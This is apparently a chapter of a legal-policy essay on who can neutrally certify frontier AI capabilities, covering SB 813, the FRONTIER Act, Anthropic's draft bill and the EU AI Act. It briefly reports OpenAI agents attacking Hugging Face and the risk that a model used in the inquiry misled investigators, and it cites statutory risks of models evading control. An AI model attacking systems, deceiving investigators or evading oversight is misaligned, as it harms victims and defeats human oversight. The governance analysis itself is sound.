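The legal presumption that computers work correctly was only one cause of the wrongful Post Office convictions. The Post Office also concealed evidence, and many defendants pleaded guilty to avoid prison. Even so, the Ministry of Justice opened a consultation in January 2025 on whether to change the presumption, and suggested leaving everyday digital records such as text messages and photographs out of any reform. The consultation closed that April with the presumption still in force.

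Even if English law keeps the presumption for cash machines and speed cameras, it would suit threshold tests poorly, for the same reasons that they are harder to trust than breath-alcohol machines. The draft note to Rule 707 suggests a better approach, in which judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

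## Who can be a neutral certifier

Cross-examination and disclosure can expose a certifier's mistakes. They work less well when a certifier makes many defensible choices about prompts, tools and scoring, most of which happen to favour the same side. No protocol can remove all judgement from these choices, so it matters who the certifier is, who chose it and who pays it.

### Four kinds of independence

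A neutral certifier would meet four separate conditions:

- It is independent of the developer, which cannot choose it, set its fee, deny it future work or edit its findings.
- It is independent of the prosecutor, who may ask for a test but does not employ the testers or decide which results they keep.
- It is free from political direction, so no minister can tell it what to find or dismiss its head over an unwelcome result.
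- It has no stake in the result, and earns the same whether the model is over or under the threshold.

The last condition is easy to overlook. A security firm that has never worked for the developer might still own shares in a rival, or sell fixes to companies whose models fail. The table gives a rough judgement of how well the likely candidates would meet the conditions.

| Possible certifier | Independent of the developer? | Independent of the prosecutor? | Free from political direction? | No stake in the result? |
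|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | No | Yes | Yes | No, because it wants repeat business |
| Government institute | Mostly, but it needs the developer's cooperation | Partly, as both work for the same government | No | Mostly |
| Non-profit evaluator | Partly, since it needs access and often free computing | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though its donors may have strong views about AI |
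| Court-appointed expert | Yes, if the judge checks for past ties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International body | Yes | Yes | Partly, because member states control its budget | Mostly |

Evaluators admit to pressure from developers. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind the state's new law on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

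Non-profits face a milder version of the same problem. METR takes no fees from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to test unreleased models. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

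TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack, to read more than 70,000 messages, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could hardly object that the certifier depended too much on OpenAI, but the public could reasonably ask whether a better-funded inquiry would have found more.

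Government institutes can pay for their own computing, but they answer to ministers. AISI is part of a British government department. Ministers renamed it in February 2025 and announced that it would have a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Department of Commerce. The Commerce Secretary's instructions to CAISI in June 2025 included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That September, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be right, but an agency with a duty to promote American AI isn't a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor. Legislators could reduce the problem by giving an institute a protected budget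 and a head with a fixed term.

In theory, court-appointed experts are the strongest candidates. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint an expert whom both sides can question and who, in a criminal case, is paid from public funds. Judges seldom do this. In a Federal Judicial Center survey that Cecil and Willging published in 1993, only about a fifth of federal judges had ever appointed one. A court also can't appoint an expert until there is a case, so the expert can't make the initial finding that a model is dangerous or warn the developer before release. She would be most useful for retesting a model when the two sides' results conflict. Even then, the judge might struggle to find someone who could run a frontier evaluation and had never worked for a frontier company.

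No international body has the power to test frontier models and certify what they can do. The closest is the scientific panel of 60 independent experts that the EU established on 1 June 2026. TNW reports that no country may supply more than three of the experts, which makes it harder for one government to dominate. The panel can alert the European Commission to a concrete risk, which allows the Commission to investigate, but an alert is not a finding that a model has passed a defined threshold.

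### What California and Illinois have enacted

None of the new state laws authorises anyone to certify that a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. The laws regulate audits of safety practices, and California also plans to officially recognise some auditors.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation, by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A company may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rules out direct financial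 stakes in the result, such as a bonus for a pass, but an assessor may still want to please a company so that it is hired again.

The Act does not require any company to hire an IVO, and it gives audits only modest legal weight. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A law-firm summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it calls the exact meaning unclear. Oddly, the wording covers the fact of an audit but not its findings. A company that did badly in an audit could try to cite it, although the other side would then presumably show the court the results.

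An early version of SB 813 went much further in the developer's favour by creating a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care if a designated private body had certified its model when the injury happened (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Legislators dropped the presumption, but even if it had survived, it concerned civil claims and a finding of safety, so a prosecutor could not have used it to prove that a model had a given capability.

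According to Mondaq, the companion law, AB 1405, allows only registered auditors to offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audited matter at the company within the past 12 months. They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help both sides in a later prosecution. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and include a signed, dated statement about compliance. The agency can remove violators from the register and refer them to the Attorney General.

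An IVO has a wider remit than an ordinary registered auditor because SB 813 describes it as expert in assessing an AI system's risks. It could carry out the 20-run network attack from the running example, but its signature on the result would have no special standing in a California criminal court.

On 18 September 2026, Newsom sped up both laws with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its recitals refer to AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols and to apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons. The agency must now publish its IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and finish its main work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November on whether to place IVOs inside frontier laboratories, have outsiders verify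 companies' safety filings, require an emergency shutdown mechanism and widen incident reporting.

The agency wrote the resulting report after consulting four outside experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. CalMatters reports that California would license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or skill. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, so that companies would no longer pick their own assessors.

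According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, IVOs would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, and officials could order an emergency shutdown. Together these measures would bring California much closer to threshold certificates, because officials would be acting on an outside body's account of what a model can do. However, the recommendations aren't binding, and the Legislature would have to pass them.

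Illinois has gone further on compulsory audits. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. The bill covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, assess its internal controls and sign the results. State officials, including the Attorney General, can see the reports. The report does not have to include any finding about what a model can do, although it could still prompt an investigation.

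Illinois does not license these auditors. They must have demonstrated competence, including access to people who understand frontier model safety, and may not share a financial interest with the developer. James and Chase Malackowski, writing in The Korea Times, note that the state has no register of auditors and no board to discipline bad ones. They founded an AI assurance company, so they have a commercial interest in the profession's growth. But they are right that the accounting firms lack experience with frontier models, while the specialist evaluators mostly test models and don't audit companies.

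### When companies choose and pay their assessors

The best evidence on whether payment corrupts an assessor comes from Gujarat, India, which required many industrial plants to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. They let 240 plants choose and pay their auditors as usual. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants, and in the second year these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

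Auditors under the old system reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most.

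The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial cannot fully separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the fixed fee and the repeat measurements. AI evaluators also have more room for honest disagreement than people measuring smoke. But that probably makes the result more worrying for AI, because a biased evaluator can skew the outcome by choosing a weak harness or a small token budget, without making up any numbers.

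Credit-rating agencies had similar incentives. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and that 83 per cent of the securities it rated triple-A that year were later downgraded. Many honest forecasters also failed to foresee the fall in house prices, so bias was not the only cause of the downgrades.

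A change in how Standard & Poor's charged for bond ratings gives cleaner evidence. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings on average than Standard & Poor's did to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

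### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Andrew Freedman is the chief executive of Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813. He wants the government to set safety outcomes and license private verifiers, which would work out how to test for them. Developers who opted in would get partial protection from liability. He hopes this system would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Verifiers would compete to improve the science of measurement, and could lose their licences if they failed to deliver the required outcomes.

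Keller Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that verifiers would compete on speed and price, and would do the least the government allowed. He expects a developer that dislikes one verifier's standards to hire another, as banks did with rating agencies. Customers may not object, because some would see light compliance as a sign that the company was concentrating on useful features, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. He also doubts that private verifiers can keep facts out of politics, since vaccines are a political issue despite the evidence that they are safe.

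Randomly assigning verifiers would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but Scholl thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. That seems too pessimistic. In Gujarat, auditors could no longer win customers by being lenient, but they could earn more by being accurate. A state could give more assignments to certifiers whose results others can reproduce. Certifiers would then compete to measure accurately, which is the kind of competition Freedman wants.

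Scholl has the better argument about developer-paid safety approvals. His argument is harder to apply to threshold certificates, because both men are discussing findings that the developer wants, and a developer may not want a threshold certificate.

### When the finding would hurt the developer

A plant owner in Gujarat wanted a low reading, and a bank wanted a high rating. Similarly, a developer facing a capability ban wants the certifier to find that its model falls below the threshold. A certifier paid by the developer is tempted to overlook a crossing, while one paid by the prosecution is tempted to report a crossing that didn't happen.

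Two certifiers with different funders could report different results without lying, and each could give a sensible reason for every choice it made. In the running example, a certifier paid by the developer might use ordinary tools, stop after 20 runs and report 8 successes. One funded by the prosecution might spend a week improving the instructions, count a disputed run or two as successes and report 14.

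Experts can lean towards whoever hires them even when they are trying to be fair. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on standard measures of risk. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. Some crime laboratories have a more direct incentive to favour one side. *The Criminal Justice System Creates Incentives for False Convictions* (Koppl and Sacks, 2013) describes American states that fund these laboratories partly through fees that courts impose only on convicted defendants. A certifier's funding should never depend on which conclusion it reaches.

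The direction of a certifier's bias also affects how much its findings prove. In a hypothetical example, half of the models under suspicion are over the threshold. A developer-paid certifier catches 60 per cent of the models over the threshold and wrongly flags 1 per cent of those below it, while a prosecution-funded certifier catches 95 per cent and wrongly flags 15 per cent.

| Certifier | How often a finding of "over" is right | How often a finding of "under" is right |
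|---|---|---|
| Developer-paid | 98 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Prosecution-funded | 86 per cent | 94 per cent |

A certifier is most believable when its finding goes against the side that pays it. A prosecutor has excellent evidence if the developer's own auditor finds that the model crossed the threshold, and should probably drop the case if a police laboratory finds that it didn't. But nobody can plan an enforcement system around such findings, because the certifiers have an incentive not to reach them.

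### Random assignment, pooled fees and blind retests

Under random assignment, an official body would keep a list of qualified certifiers and draw one for each test. Neither the developer nor the prosecutor could then reward a certifier with more work. Brundage and colleagues suggest other ways to stop companies shopping for auditors, including standard terms of engagement and waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and auditing firms. They also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A body like that could also draw the certifier for each test.

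Random assignment works less well in a small market. If only three organisations can test a frontier model for hacking ability, each will be assigned to the same developer about a third of the time, so it will still want to stay on good terms with that developer. Random assignment is also politically difficult. After the financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning rating agencies to securities. The commission reported in 2012 but never adopted such a system.

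With pooled fees, developers do not pay their certifiers directly. Anthropic's policy framework includes government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The amounts would be manageable. Twenty inquiries a year, each using $400,000 of computing, would cost $8 million, plus staff. Eight companies with revenue of $500 million each could cover the $8 million with a levy of 0.2 per cent. The prosecutor's department should not control the fund, or the certifier would depend on the prosecutor instead of the developer. The fund should also buy the computing time, so that no certifier has to ask the company under investigation for free credits.

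Even a well-funded certifier needs access to the model. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 urging companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them all the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. If several groups have access, a developer gains less by shutting out one whose findings embarrassed it.

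In a blind retest, a second certifier repeats the test without knowing the first result. Gujarat's engineers rechecked only a sample, which was enough because each auditor visited many plants. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and engineers recheck a random fifth of all readings, they have about an 89 per cent chance of rechecking at least one false reading. At that rate, a certifier that biases a single AI evaluation would have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a retest. The state should therefore pay for a retest of every positive result that a prosecutor intends to use.

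An oversight body could also test certifiers on models whose abilities it already knows. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory independent of the police, slips mock cases into its analysts' ordinary work. Similarly, the oversight body could send a certifier an older public model under a code name and ask for a full evaluation. The certifier might recognise the model from its answers, but a little further training would make that harder. Some of these models should be clearly below the threshold, because otherwise the exercise would reward certifiers that call everything dangerous.

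### Liability for false certificates

Penalties for false findings give a certifier a reason to take care, but only if they are large enough. Scholl notes that the accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000. If a certifier expected to earn $2 million in future work from a false finding and had a 10 per cent chance of being caught, that fine would cost it $74,500 on average. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to make cheating unprofitable. The threat of losing its licence might deter it more, provided that the state has other certifiers and can manage without the one it closes.

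Ordinary civil liability would also give certifiers more to fear from finding that a model has crossed a threshold than from missing a crossing. A developer that had to withdraw a model because of a false positive could claim enormous losses and afford excellent lawyers. If a certifier missed a dangerous capability, the eventual victims might never learn of the test, or might be unable to prove that the error contributed to their harm.

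An imprisoned employee might have less protection than the company. In *Briscoe v. LaHue* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police officers cannot be sued for damages under federal civil-rights law over false testimony at trial, although prosecutors can still charge them with perjury. A legislature could instead punish certifiers for knowing or reckless falsehoods, whether they overstate or understate a system's capabilities, and protect them from claims over honest mistakes if they followed the protocol and kept complete records. It should also set up a fund to compensate people harmed by those mistakes.

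### Inspectors who do not punish

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has long experience making dangerous findings about powerful governments. Its inspectors establish facts, but it does not enforce criminal law. Its member states, the UN Security Council or national courts decide what to do about the findings.

In 2014, the OPCW created a fact-finding mission for Syria to establish whether anyone had used chemicals as weapons there, but not who. A separate team, run jointly with the UN from 2015, identified those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The following year, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself, and it set up a new team to do so. In 2020, this team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in 2017. It also said that it was not a court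 and could not assign individual criminal responsibility. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

An AI certifier should report only its test result. If it also recommended prosecution, an acquittal would embarrass it, so it would have a stake in defending its test.

The OPCW's laboratory rules are also worth copying. The OPCW sends samples from an investigation to at least two approved laboratories, along with control samples, and doesn't tell the laboratories which are which. To keep their approval, laboratories must pass regular tests on samples whose contents the OPCW knows. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails the test.

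A certifier that only establishes facts and leaves penalties to others can still face political pressure. In 2002, the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who had been trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. An international tribunal ruled the next year that his dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get the job back. The head of an AI certifier would need protection before a dismissal, such as a fixed term that only a court can end early.

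## Orders and fines based on an outside finding

If a certifier only reports what a model did in a test, officials still have to decide how to respond. They may want to suspend the model, refuse it a licence or fine its developer. None of these sends anyone to prison, so courts usually accept weaker evidence than at a criminal trial, and a legislature can sometimes require the developer to prove that its model is safe.

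### Why weaker evidence can be enough

The usual civil standard of proof, more likely than not, also applies outside the courts. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court accepted it for a formal agency hearing, even though the agency had permanently barred a fund manager from his profession. In the running example, the model completed the attack in 14 of 20 runs. If the test was sound and every success rate was equally likely beforehand, there is about a 96 per cent chance that the true rate is above 50 per cent. That easily meets the civil standard, although a criminal jury might still have a reasonable doubt because of the stray answer file.

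The burden of persuasion matters most when the evidence is balanced. Suppose the model had succeeded in 10 of the 20 runs. An agency trying to withdraw it from the market would normally fail, because the Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden in formal hearings on whoever proposes the order. But a developer seeking a licence to release the same model would also fail, because it would have to persuade the agency. Drug companies have worked under a similar rule for decades. They must show that a new drug is safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration can refuse approval without proving that the drug is dangerous.

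Treating a licence applicant this way is fairly reasonable, because the developer has the model and can run the test another 200 times, and a refusal leaves the developer no worse off than before it applied. The argument is weaker once the model is on the market, because customers depend on it and a mistaken withdrawal hurts them as well as the developer.

Officials can sometimes justify a suspension even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model will help someone do $20 billion of damage in the next month, and a month's suspension would cost $300 million. The suspension is worthwhile because the expected damage is $2 billion. American courts have long allowed this kind of precaution. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city inspectors destroy food they believed was rotten before any hearing took place, because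 the owner could sue afterwards.

The same reasoning can't justify a fine, because a fine is for something the developer has already done, and a 10 per cent chance that it broke the law is not enough to fine it. The reasoning supports a short suspension much better than a permanent one, since a few weeks of further testing should show whether the danger is real.

### When a civil fine counts as punishment

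American courts seldom stop a legislature from avoiding the safeguards of a criminal trial by calling a punishment civil. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), oil had leaked from a drilling site into an Oklahoma creek. The operator reported the leak, as the law required, and the Coast Guard fined him $500. He argued that the fine was really criminal, so the government could not use his own report against him. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that if Congress meant a penalty to be civil, courts will treat it as civil unless there is "the clearest proof" that it is punitive in purpose or effect. An AI developer could similarly have to report its own test results and then pay a civil fine based on them.

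In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), bank regulators accused three Oklahoma bankers of arranging improper loans. The bankers agreed to pay fines and stay out of banking unless the regulators let them back in. Prosecutors later charged them over the same loans, and the bankers argued that this would punish them twice. The Supreme Court allowed the prosecution because the earlier penalties were civil, even though they were partly meant to deter others. Prosecutors could therefore still charge a developer over a model release for which a regulator had already fined it. They would have to prove the capability again, this time beyond reasonable doubt.

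The Court has been stricter about who imposes the fine. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), an in-house judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission had found that a hedge-fund manager misled investors, and the agency had fined him and his firm $300,000. The Court held 6–3 that he was entitled to a jury trial in federal court, because the fine was meant to punish and deter and the charge closely resembled a common-law fraud claim. It distinguished *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), which had let an agency impose fines without a jury for breaches of new workplace-safety rules.

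A limit on what an AI model can do doesn't resemble a traditional common-law claim, so an agency could argue that *Atlas Roofing* lets it impose fines without a jury trial. A cautious legislature would make the agency sue in court anyway. The developer would get a jury, but the agency would only have to show that its case was more likely true than not.

European courts pay much less attention to what the legislature calls a penalty. In *Engel v Netherlands* (1976), which concerned soldiers facing military discipline, the European Court of Human Rights said it would also consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the possible punishment. In *Menarini v Italy* (2011), the Italian competition authority fined a company €6 million for fixing the price of diabetes tests. The European Court treated the fine as criminal but still found no violation, because Italian courts could fully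 review the facts and the law. An agency can therefore impose a large fine if the developer can then take the whole dispute to a court.

Faegre Drinker (2026) describes an American proposal, the Kill Switch Act, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency AI order from the Secretary of Homeland Security. Thirty days of disobedience could cost $600 million. An American court would probably still call that a civil penalty, but the European Court would almost certainly call it criminal.

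### The FRONTIER Act

A pending American bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model after a warning from an outside assessor. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill. Under the July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), only a "very large frontier developer" would have to retain an IVO. To qualify as one, a company must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Over the past three years, the company and its affiliates must also have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. A company with $8 billion in revenue and $9 billion in spending would not need an IVO, but would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework.

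A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, methods, staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. An IVO would lose its licence if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The last ground would not apply if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored.

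The developer would still pick its own IVO, with the problems that causes, but it would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not press for changes before officials saw it.

The IVO's main finding would be whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its "catastrophic risk", not whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out certain harmful acts, such as a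 cyberattack, without human oversight, or evading control. An IVO that saw a model complete an attack in 14 of 20 runs would still have to estimate who would use the model and how much damage they would do.

If the IVO decided that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The referral would have no legal force of its own, so the Secretary could ignore it. The Secretary could also issue an order without a referral.

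The bill defines "imminent" only as present or impending, which could mean an attack tomorrow or next year. Drug law uses a similar phrase, "imminent hazard". In 1977, the federal health secretary applied it to phenformin, a diabetes drug linked to fatal build-ups of lactic acid, and suspended the drug's approval. A federal judge in Washington refused to block the order, and accepted that the government did not have to show a sudden crisis. The danger to patients during the ordinary process of withdrawing a drug could be enough. A Commerce Secretary could make a similar argument about a model that criminals might exploit at any time, although the drug officials had records of patient deaths to support theirs.

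An IVO would face more risk from a false alarm than from a missed danger. The bill protects it from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The protection doesn't clearly cover a developer's claim for revenue lost because of a mistaken referral. The bill also sets no fine for an IVO that misses the 72-hour deadline, although the Under Secretary could revoke its licence.

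### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Before the order, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.

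At this hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes this as the burden of justifying the order, but the bill's wording is less demanding than that sounds. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence." Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor and define it as enough information for a reasonable belief. To bar the contractor for longer, officials need to show that the misconduct was more likely than not. If courts borrowed the contracting definition of "adequate evidence," the Secretary could keep a model suspended without showing that it was probably dangerous.

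That is defensible for a few weeks, but a final order could follow from the same hearing. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding on the latest facts. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary had chosen, would also decide whether the Secretary had enough evidence.

Published methods for assessing the danger could make the decision less arbitrary. If the Secretary had published such methods, a final order would have to include a technical assessment that applied them. However, the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any, and without them a final order would not have to include a technical assessment.

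The developer could wait weeks before it could fully challenge a provisional order in court. Suppose the Secretary serves the order on 1 March, the developer asks for a hearing on 11 March, and the Secretary rejects its objections on 10 April. The order would lapse on 15 April, after 45 days. Until the Secretary replaced it with a final order, the developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let it lapse instead, the developer would apparently have no way to get an ordinary court ruling on the six weeks it had lost.

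After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, where it would have to show that the order was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The judge would mostly ask whether the Secretary had reached a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, not whether the model was dangerous. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

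A company that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each violation, and each further day would count as another violation. The Attorney General would have to sue to collect the penalty, so the bill avoids the problem in *Jarkesy*. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a jury would decide whether the company had disobeyed, and a judge would set the amount. Neither could reconsider whether a final order was valid. Wilful disobedience would also be a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, so the order would serve as a predicate order.

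An order would normally cover modified versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer that had trained away the danger could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

The July text is unlikely to become law unchanged. Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. Trahan's new version would reportedly override only less strict state laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, the July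 version will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it hasn't passed.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed requiring the government to persuade a judge before it suspends a model. Politico reported on 16 October that the company was showing lawmakers a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

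The next step would be very different from the one in the FRONTIER Act. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that even if Commerce agreed with the evaluator, it could not suspend the model on its own and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The published accounts of the draft don't specify how sure the judge would have to be. If the draft leaves this open, the judge would probably require the government to show that the danger was more likely than not before issuing a lasting order. For a temporary order, the judge would weigh the apparent strength of the government's case against the harm either side might suffer from a mistake.

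| Step | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| First suspension | The Secretary decides alone, after a preliminary determination | Commerce must persuade a judge |
| Keeping the suspension in place | The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing, but also decides the result | Probably for Commerce to justify to the judge |
| Ending it in court | The developer must show that the final order was unreasonable or unlawful | Not reported |
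| Fine for disobedience | The Attorney General must prove the breach in court | Not reported |

Asking a judge first would protect an unpopular developer from a hostile administration. This could be quick, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But a judge who had never seen a capability evaluation would have to understand one very quickly, and the model would stay on the market until the judge decided. Delay harms mainly the developer under the FRONTIER Act and mainly the public under Anthropic's draft.

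One possible compromise is to let the Secretary, acting alone, suspend a model for three or four days, after which the suspension would end unless a judge extended it. The evaluator could repeat its test during that time, and to get an extension the government would have to defend the result to someone outside the department.

Both bills set a high threshold for intervention. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that under Anthropic's draft, the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion. The qualifying dangers in Anthropic's draft are biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological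 and nuclear weapons, and models that commit theft or extortion without human oversight.

CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an interest in making suspensions harder to impose, especially after it lost the use of two of its models in June. That interest is a reason to read the draft carefully, but not a reason to reject judicial approval.

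### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to assign the burden of proof. The Act imposes extra duties on providers, the companies that put models on the market, if their general-purpose models present "systemic risk". Providers must test these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. A model is normally placed in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

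A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line of 10^25 operations or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, but it must provide evidence. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the duties apply. For example, a company that used 2 × 10^25 operations on a badly designed model could submit scores far below its rivals' and explain why better tools would not close the gap. Such arguments should become easier as leading models improve, because the line stays the same unless the Commission changes it.

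The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, but it has to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The criteria include benchmark results, the model's ability to act autonomously and the number of businesses using it. A provider has to wait six months after the designation before asking the Commission to reconsider.

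The scientific panel can also prompt the Commission to act by issuing an alert. It needs only reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. This is a low standard, but an alert doesn't by itself restrict the provider.

The Commission can then appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and require the provider to give them access through its software interface or by other means, including source code. This is closer to threshold certification than anything in the FRONTIER Act, because officials choose the testers. The experts' result would not bind the Commission, which could ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

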